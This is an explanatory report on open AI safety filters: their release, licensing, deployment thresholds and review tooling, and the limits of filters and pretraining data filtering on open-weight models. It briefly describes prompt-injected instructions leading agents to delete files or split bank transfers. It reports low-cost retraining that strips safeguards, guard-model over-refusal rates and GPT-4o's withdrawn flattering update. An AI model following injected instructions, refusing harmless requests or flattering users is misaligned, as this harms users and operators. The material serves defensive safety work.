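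*SafeHarness* gives each tool call one of three verdicts. It allows calls it judges safe, blocks those it judges unsafe, and sends uncertain ones to a slower analysis, so most calls avoid the extra delay. Each verdict has a fixed risk score: 0.15 for safe, 0.55 for uncertain and 0.85 for unsafe. Operators shouldn't treat these scores as probabilities, because every uncertain call gets the same one.

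### Limits on tools

Restricting an agent's permissions can make a harmful action impossible, while a classifier only makes it less likely. An agent with no access to a folder can't delete its contents, even if it reads a document containing instructions to do so. *AgentTrust* treats this kind of isolation as necessary and adds its own filter as a further layer.

The banking example shows why limits may work better than classifiers here. If the bank capped the agent's transfers at $10,000 a day, the second payment of $9,999 would take the total over the cap, and ordinary software could refuse it without judging anyone's intentions. The cap would have to apply to the daily total, since a limit on each payment failed in the example.

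Limits on an agent's tools can't prevent every mistake, and they also block some useful work. A payment of 200 yuan to the wrong person named Zhang Wei would fall below any sensible cap, and an agent that can't send email can't reply to it. An operator could first remove the tools that an agent doesn't need and cap the others, then use a classifier or ask the user about the remaining actions that are hard to undo.

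## How filters are released, documented and kept running

Operators that have chosen a filter still have to obtain it, connect it to a product and keep it working. The difficulty depends partly on what the developer shares. Weights let operators run and fine-tune the filter. Training data lets them look for missing languages or skewed labels, and test data lets them check the developer's scores. Sample policies save them some drafting, and surrounding software sends the filter's results to the people who act on them.

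Developers share weights more readily than data. ROOST notes that models are becoming easier to publish, but the data for testing and fine-tuning them is not. Two recent releases address this shortage with synthetic data. Roblox published invented group chats to test its classifier for personal information. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, published the prompts that generated the training data for its suicide-prevention filter, so other developers can adapt the method to another language.

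| Filter | Shared besides the weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Guide to writing policies | Apache 2.0 |
| CoPE-B, text version | Sample policies | Apache 2.0 |
| Shieldstral | Technical report | Apache 2.0 |
| Mila's guardrail | Prompts for generating training data | Apache 2.0 |
| WildGuard | Training data | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Most of the training data | Gemma terms for the base model |
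| Llama Guard 4 | Documentation | Llama licence |

### What the licences permit

Apache 2.0 gives a small operator the most freedom. The operator can use the filter in a paid product, modify it and pass it on, as long as it keeps the licence and copyright notices. According to the model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the licence has no copyleft rule, so the operator can distribute a modified version under different terms.

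Meta's Llama licence and Google's Gemma terms also allow commercial use, but both prohibit certain uses, and an operator that redistributes the filter must pass on the conditions. Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which won't affect a small operator. A non-commercial licence lets a researcher compare filters, but a company would need the developer's permission to put the filter in a product it sells.

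Licence terms can change from one version to the next. Roblox released *voice-safety-classifier-v2* under a Creative Commons licence that requires adapted versions to carry the same licence, then moved version 3 to Apache 2.0. Access can also be restricted separately from the licence. In December 2025, users had to request Roblox's approval before using its personal-information classifier, according to Microsoft's catalogue entry *roblox-roblox-pii-classifier*.

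### ROOST and its funders

ROOST grew out of research at Columbia University that Mozilla supported with a small grant, according to Surman and Bdeir's *ROOST*. It launched in February 2025 at the Paris AI Action Summit with $28 million in initial funding. Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group* reports that these four companies were behind the launch and that partner companies supply money and technical expertise. Philanthropies also contribute. Partners also agreed to use the tools and contribute code, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*.

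Some of ROOST's funders therefore also release filters through it. This gives them a reason to keep contributing, but ROOST also writes the announcements and case studies about their products and wants to host comparisons between filters. Its posts do report weaknesses, such as Shieldstral's poorer results with brief policies, but operators should still look for independent tests before relying on its recommendations.

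ROOST opened its Model Community in October 2025 alongside gpt-oss-safeguard. The community has a public repository and holds regular office hours where operators can question the developers. It added CoPE-B in May 2026, followed by Mila's guardrail, Shieldstral and three tools from Roblox.

Mila's filter checks only a chatbot's answers, looking for text that encourages suicide or self-harm or gives instructions for either. It can run on an ordinary processor. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples and recall of about 0.89 on a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded cases. The lower figure is probably the better guide to real conversations, but the developers have not yet established how well the filter works on them.

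Roblox contributed its voice classifier, its classifier for personal information and a tool called Sentinel. The personal information classifier flags people who ask for personal details as well as people who give them. "What school do you go to?" contains no personal data, but a safety team may want to know that a stranger asked a child that question. Sentinel adds up weak signals across a user's recent messages to find patterns such as grooming. It compares the messages with harmless examples and with messages that moderators removed for endangering children. Operators supply the examples from their own platforms, so a new platform with few past cases may struggle to set it up.

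In October, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) announced another addition, PolicyLM. The model has 1.7 billion parameters and is fast enough for live chat because it scores a message against several categories of the operator's policy in one pass.

### Osprey and Coop

ROOST also maintains two programs that act on a filter's verdicts. Discord donated the first, a rules engine called Osprey. Its rules can combine a verdict with other information, such as an account's age. Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* describes a rule of about 20 lines against T-shirt spam. The rule labels an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list and uses a known spam domain.

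Bluesky's analysts previously had to ask an engineer to add each rule to the code. With Osprey, they write the rules themselves and produce 22 a month, up from 13. The system handles more than 45 million events and takes over 100,000 actions a day. Chang gives no error rates, so it is unclear how many of those actions were correct.

The second, Coop, is the review system that also sends child-safety reports to NCMEC. It began as Cove, a start-up's hosted product. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 and spent several months rebuilding it so that other organisations could run it themselves. ROOST's *User Guide* describes rules that act automatically or send an item to a queue for human review.

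When ROOST released Coop 1.0 in June 2026, Coop and Osprey still ran independently. ROOST was working on a connection that would show reviewers what Osprey had flagged and feed their decisions back into Osprey's rules. Operators without the staff to run Coop can rent a hosted version from Musubi, although they then depend on a supplier again.

### Assembling a filter for a small platform

Suppose a small company runs a service where people practise English with a chatbot and each other. Users send 10,000 messages a day. The rules forbid harassment, sexual content and requests for personal details.

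Ponak and colleagues suggest choosing a filter by its accuracy on the operator's own policy, its cost at the operator's scale, its speed and how easily it adapts when the policy changes. The company has one consumer graphics card, so it can't run CoPE-B, which needs 80 gigabytes of memory. It also expects to revise its rules, so a filter with a fixed taxonomy would suit it less well. It therefore tries Shieldstral.

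Next, the company has to put its messages into the filter's input format. For Shieldstral, it writes one yes/no question for each of the three rules. Its software checks each message against all three questions, which adds up to 30,000 checks a day, and keeps the highest of the three scores.

To choose a threshold, staff label 1,000 safe messages and 100 harmful ones from the service's own records and run the filter on them. The table is based on invented results and the assumption that 1% of daily messages are harmful.

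| Threshold | Safe messages flagged | Harmful messages caught | Expected flags per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 | 585 |
| 0.7 | 20 of 1,000 | 84 of 100 | 282 |
| 0.9 | 5 of 1,000 | 65 of 100 | about 115 |

The choice of threshold depends on how many flags people can review. Six reviewers at Kyodo, a messaging platform that uses Coop, handled roughly 5,600 cases in one week, or about 930 each. At that rate, the English-practice service would need four or five reviewers with a threshold of 0.5 and about two with 0.7. The service chooses 0.7 and sends the flags to Coop, with a separate queue for each rule. It could also hide messages that score above 0.9 until someone reviews them, which would delay about 50 safe messages a day.

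Coop logs every decision. The company should also save the score, the filter's version and the exact wording of the question, so it can later work out why a result changed. Flags that reviewers overturn show which question causes the most false positives.

Harmful messages that the filter misses never reach the queue. With the figures above, only about one unflagged message in 600 is harmful, so a random sample would contain very few. It is better to sample messages that score between 0.5 and 0.7. About 2% of these are harmful, so a sample of 200 would contain around four. This check would still overlook harmful messages with very low scores, and the company has to rely on users' reports to find those.

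### What a common interface saves

Switching to another filter normally means rewriting part of this software. According to *any-guardrail*, each guard model has its own prompts, harm categories or training, which makes comparisons needlessly complicated. Mozilla.ai built the any-guardrail library to give guard models a common interface. The operator's program calls each filter in a similar way and receives the result in the same fields: whether the content is acceptable, which categories it violates, a score and an explanation.

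The fields can still be empty. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the library returns no score for that filter because the model gives only a verdict. If the English-practice service switched to it, the code might keep running, but there would be no score to compare with the threshold of 0.7. Even when two filters return scores, 0.7 can mean something different for each, so an operator who switches between them has to choose a new threshold.

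The library also treats content as unacceptable if it can't find a verdict in gpt-oss-safeguard's output. This is cautious, but a formatting fault can block a harmless message. The software marks these cases separately, and operators should count them apart from real violations. The interface accepts only one piece of text for this filter, so operators have to include any earlier messages in that text.

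The documentation also includes results from Mozilla.ai's tests, in which gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 10% of harmless prompts on XSTest and 44% on OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. An operator could use these figures to decide what to test first. They are harder to compare with other results, because Mozilla.ai's own benchmark registry requires matching dataset versions for a comparison and the page lists every version as "unspecified".

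### Evidence that operators use open filters

Most public figures on adoption are download counts. *Open Collaboration in Action* (Chang, Jernite and Shen, December 2025) reported that gpt-oss-safeguard had passed 40,000 downloads a month. An image classifier from FalconsAI had 90.5 million, the second-highest figure on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Roblox (2026) reports more than 70,000 downloads of its voice classifier since its first release in 2024.

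These download counts don't show how many operators use a filter. A server that fetches the model every time it restarts can add many downloads, while a company that downloads it once and copies it to a hundred machines may add only one. Some people download a filter only to test it briefly. The counts also don't show which threshold an operator chose or whether anyone reads the flags.

The owner of a hosted service can count requests, which measures use more directly than counting downloads. Google's Perspective API processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reviews 241 papers that used or studied the API. Of the 223 it sorts by purpose, 83 tested the API as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data.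 A similar review of open guard models, or a survey of operators, would provide more information about how the models are used than download counts do.

ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) reports that Kyodo pays $260 a month to run Coop, 60% less than the alternatives. The $260 covers servers and related services, not reviewers' time. Kyodo filed 19 child-safety reports in less than two weeks. ROOST says these threats would otherwise have gone undetected, but gives no comparable count from before Kyodo switched to Coop.

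The case is also weaker evidence for open filters than it first appears, because Kyodo's software combines an open review console with a filter that isn't open, OpenAI's hosted Moderation API. Wikimedia's work on running CoPE-B is more direct evidence of interest in an open guard model, though writing the code is only an early step. Mistral built Shieldstral for its own needs, including moderation in its Vibe product. This shows that Mistral considers the filter useful, but not that small operators can manage it.

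Kyodo's experience also shows how much help a small team may need. Its developers struggled at first because Coop's documentation was incomplete, and members of the ROOST community helped them find errors and reduce storage use. Kyodo's chief executive praised the support, including a fix that arrived within two days. Other operators can't count on the same attention if many more ask for help.

### The end of Perspective API

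Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017, will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the company stopped accepting new access requests in February and will not directly help users migrate. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and mentions alternatives without recommending one. Replies on a support page for the forum software Discourse suggest using general-purpose language models with automated rules.

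Operators who replace Perspective will need to set new thresholds as well as change their code. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores using a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so an old threshold has no direct equivalent in another filter. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages compared with Perspective's 18 and, according to its documentation, rates profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. OpenAI's Moderation API is free but poses the same risk as Perspective, because OpenAI controls the service and can change the model without changing its name.

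Hartmann and colleagues advise researchers to save Perspective's scores before the shutdown, along with the date and settings. They have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Operators could save scores for a sample of their own messages and compare them with a replacement's scores. But they should use human labels to choose the new threshold, because a filter tuned to match Perspective would also reproduce its mistakes.

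Jigsaw had already changed Perspective without announcing every update or letting users stay on an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. An operator that kept the same threshold could have seen a similar fall in flags even if its own users' behaviour hadn't changed.

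### Permanent weights and ageing filters

Open weights protect operators from this kind of change. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* described it as a resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This is largely true of copies people already have, because Apache 2.0 grants permanent rights. OpenAI could remove its download page but couldn't stop others from using and sharing their copies. The promise doesn't cover later versions, bug fixes or support.

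A filter that is never updated gets worse at its job as people invent new slurs and coded phrases. Hartmann and colleagues accept that this gave Jigsaw a good reason to retrain Perspective, but they object that Jigsaw did so without clear version numbers or a record of the changes. With open weights, an operator can keep using the old version until it has tested the new one, but someone still has to produce the new one.

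Updates can bring large improvements. Version 3 of Roblox's voice classifier raised recall by a relative 14% across the languages that version 2 supported. But an update can also make a filter worse for a particular operator, as CoPE-B's lower score on sexual content shows. The English-practice service should therefore test each new version on its labelled messages before switching, and add recent messages to the set so that it reflects how users write now.

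Hartmann and colleagues argue that people track the policy prompts they write for guard models no better than Jigsaw tracked its models. An operator can easily fix its part of this problem by giving each policy a version number and storing that number with every verdict.

Paying for updates to the filters themselves is harder. ROOST revived several abandoned projects in 2025 and heard repeatedly that small and mid-sized safety teams were overloaded. Some advanced features on its roadmap depend on continued funding and a larger team. Hartmann and colleagues want several institutions to share the cost, so that the work slows rather than stops if one funder leaves, but they note that grants usually end long before filters stop needing maintenance.

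A company can transfer a tool it no longer wants to maintain. Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to MLCommons in 2022, and Cove's technology continues as Coop. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw either to transfer Perspective to a group that can maintain it or to help fund a successor. They have also asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and labelling guidelines before the service closes.

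## What filters cannot do once the weights are public

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to run a filter with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes filters as valuable to release with a model but trivial for users to disable. How much this matters depends on who runs the model and what they want from it.

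### Careful operators, careless operators and people who want harmful output

A filter is most useful to a careful operator whose users may misuse the product. Users of the English-practice service, for example, reach the model only through the company's software, so they can't switch the filter off, although some harmful messages will still get through.

A careless operator may never install a filter. François and colleagues use the term "inappropriate deployments" for harm that arises without abuse, because a system is immature or people misunderstand what it can do. For example, a shop might put a downloaded model into its customer-service chat without a filter, and the model might give a distressed customer dangerous advice that a filter might have caught. Software for running open models could turn filters on by default, as closed services and some image generators do, because an operator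 who gives safety little thought will probably leave the default settings alone.

A person who wants harmful output can run the model without a filter. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Filters on email services and social networks can still help if the output reaches them, but not if the person keeps it private.

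### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data before release. The effect of this offline filtering remains in every copy of the weights. Safeguards added later are much weaker, and researchers have repeatedly found that people with access to the weights can undo them with few resources.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on all the data. For others, they first removed biology text that could be relevant to weapons.

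The filter first searched documents for terms on a keyword list and passed about 91% of them without further checks. A small classifier then reviewed the rest. In the data for the last phase of training, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the keyword list had flagged. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase.

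The team tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions that served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so the team left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also tested the models without showing them the choices together. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood.

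That is still a small amount of retraining, about 0.05% of the original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that obtaining the text may be the main obstacle, noting that the datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much expert effort a dangerous dataset would take.

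The models trained on filtered data could still answer questions when given a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could make up for some of what such a model hadn't learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little in such cases, because the user could read the source directly. How the data is filtered also matters, and Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one version of filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

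Data filtering also seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for behaviour such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge. Data filtering is therefore a poor substitute for the guard models that check chatbots for harassment or hate speech.

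#### Filtering words instead of documents

A document about farming may contain one paragraph on disease, and removing the whole document from the training data also discards the useful text around that paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

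The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. These ratios measure the models' medical ability at release, not how hard it would be to restore later. Restoring it took 13 times as much retraining after filtering as after a standard "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model.

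Filtering a subject out of a model's training data might also leave the model unable to identify questions that it should refuse. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering didn't cause this problem. After refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained without the medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

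#### A test on protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, applied data filtering to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, and had almost no effect on performance on other proteins.

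Restoring the lost performance also cost more as the models grew, but the highest estimate was only $79 of processor time. The effect of filtering also varied widely between viruses. In one of the largest filtered models, a single virus family accounted for more than three-quarters of the measured drop in sequence-prediction performance, so filtering offered much less protection for the others.

### Training that resists later changes

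Developers can also try to train a model so that it is hard to modify for harmful purposes. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose such methods often report that the methods withstand retraining on thousands of examples, but outside testers have generally defeated them within several hundred retraining steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

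Casper and colleagues suggest that these methods might work better during the main training phase than after it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested a version of this idea, again with medicine as the stand-in. The researchers removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

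The table shows how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Model parameters | Data filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
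| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, although Glarou and Jaggi used a milder setting for the largest model, so the last row isn't strictly comparable. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's training data. The figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions.

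Few developers say they use any of these methods. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten popular language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of what the model could do after harmful modification. None mentioned training the model to resist such changes. Developers may have done more than they reported, but an operator choosing a model can't tell.

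### Hosting sites and cloud providers

Sites that distribute models can ban harmful ones and remove those that break the rules. This makes harmful models harder to find, but Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify violations reliably among so many models. Current methods would need millions of pairwise comparisons to trace which models derive from a banned one.

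Taking a model down also doesn't delete the copies people already have. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testing found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which has had more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can reduce this risk by giving a small group access first and publishing the weights only after fixing the problems that group finds. None of the ten models' documents mentioned this kind of staged release.

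Companies that serve closed models can check who their customers are and watch for misuse. Cloud providers could run similar identity checks on people who rent processors. Casper and colleagues list these "know your customer" checks as a possible measure for open-weight models but don't assess how well they work. The checks would probably work better against large operations than small ones. Restoring the largest protein model took at most about 20 processor-hours, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary research, and many small models run on people's own computers.

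### The dispute over openness

People who accept these limits still disagree about whether publishing weights makes AI safer. François and colleagues argue that it does, because outsiders can examine the models, operators can fix problems without waiting for the developer, and communities can adapt safeguards to their own languages and values. They cite a similar debate about security tools, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA described a general consensus that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get them anyway.

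*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) also describes the opposing view that restricting access to open models is a key way to limit harms such as disinformation and non-consensual intimate images. The main argument for restriction is that developers permanently lose control of models they release. This weakens the comparison with security tools, because a company with vulnerable software wants to install the fix, but someone who misuses a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

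Good evidence supports the narrower claims on both sides of the debate over open weights. People remove safeguards from open models and use the models to make abuse images, and no developer can recall every copy. Open weights have also made useful safety work possible. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Many filters, such as HaloGuard 2.0, are adapted from open models.

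Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much more harm open-weight models will cause than closed ones. Measuring this would require knowing what people do with downloaded models and what they could have done without them, but nobody can monitor all the copies.

People also disagree partly because they have different users in mind. Local adaptation and independent testing mostly help careful operators, while the loss of safeguards matters most when someone wants harmful output. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks may therefore depend on what a model can do. A model that writes insults adds little to what people can already do, but one that could help design a dangerous virus might allow a single person to cause great harm.

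The two sides also overlap. Kevin Klyman of Stanford University co-wrote both the Columbia Convening paper and *Open Technical Problems*. Casper and colleagues want a mix of open and closed models and call for more openness about safety methods and tests as well as weights.

### What EU law now requires

The European Union now comes close to requiring filters against non-consensual sexual or intimate content and child sexual abuse material. A ban on AI systems that generate such material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

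The ban covers apps built for this purpose and also systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material if the provider hasn't taken reasonable safety measures, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. A general-purpose image generator could therefore be illegal if it lacks safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate measures. An operator might use an input filter to block requests to undress someone and an output filter to check the finished picture.

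Filtering non-consensual nude images is hard to automate because a filter can detect nudity, but the picture doesn't show whether the person consented. An operator may have to block all realistic nude images of identifiable people or collect proof of consent separately.

The ban's effect on a developer who publishes only weights is less clear. The ban applies to AI systems, and Basdevant and colleagues note that the AI Act treats a model as only one component of a system, which also needs parts such as a user interface. The duty therefore falls most clearly on a company that turns a model into a product. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the political agreement behind the ban also covered deployers, the Act's term for those who use AI systems.

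This gives careless operators a strong reason to add safeguards. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can more easily inspect a product on sale than discover what someone does with a modified model at home, but product checks may also be uneven at first. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.
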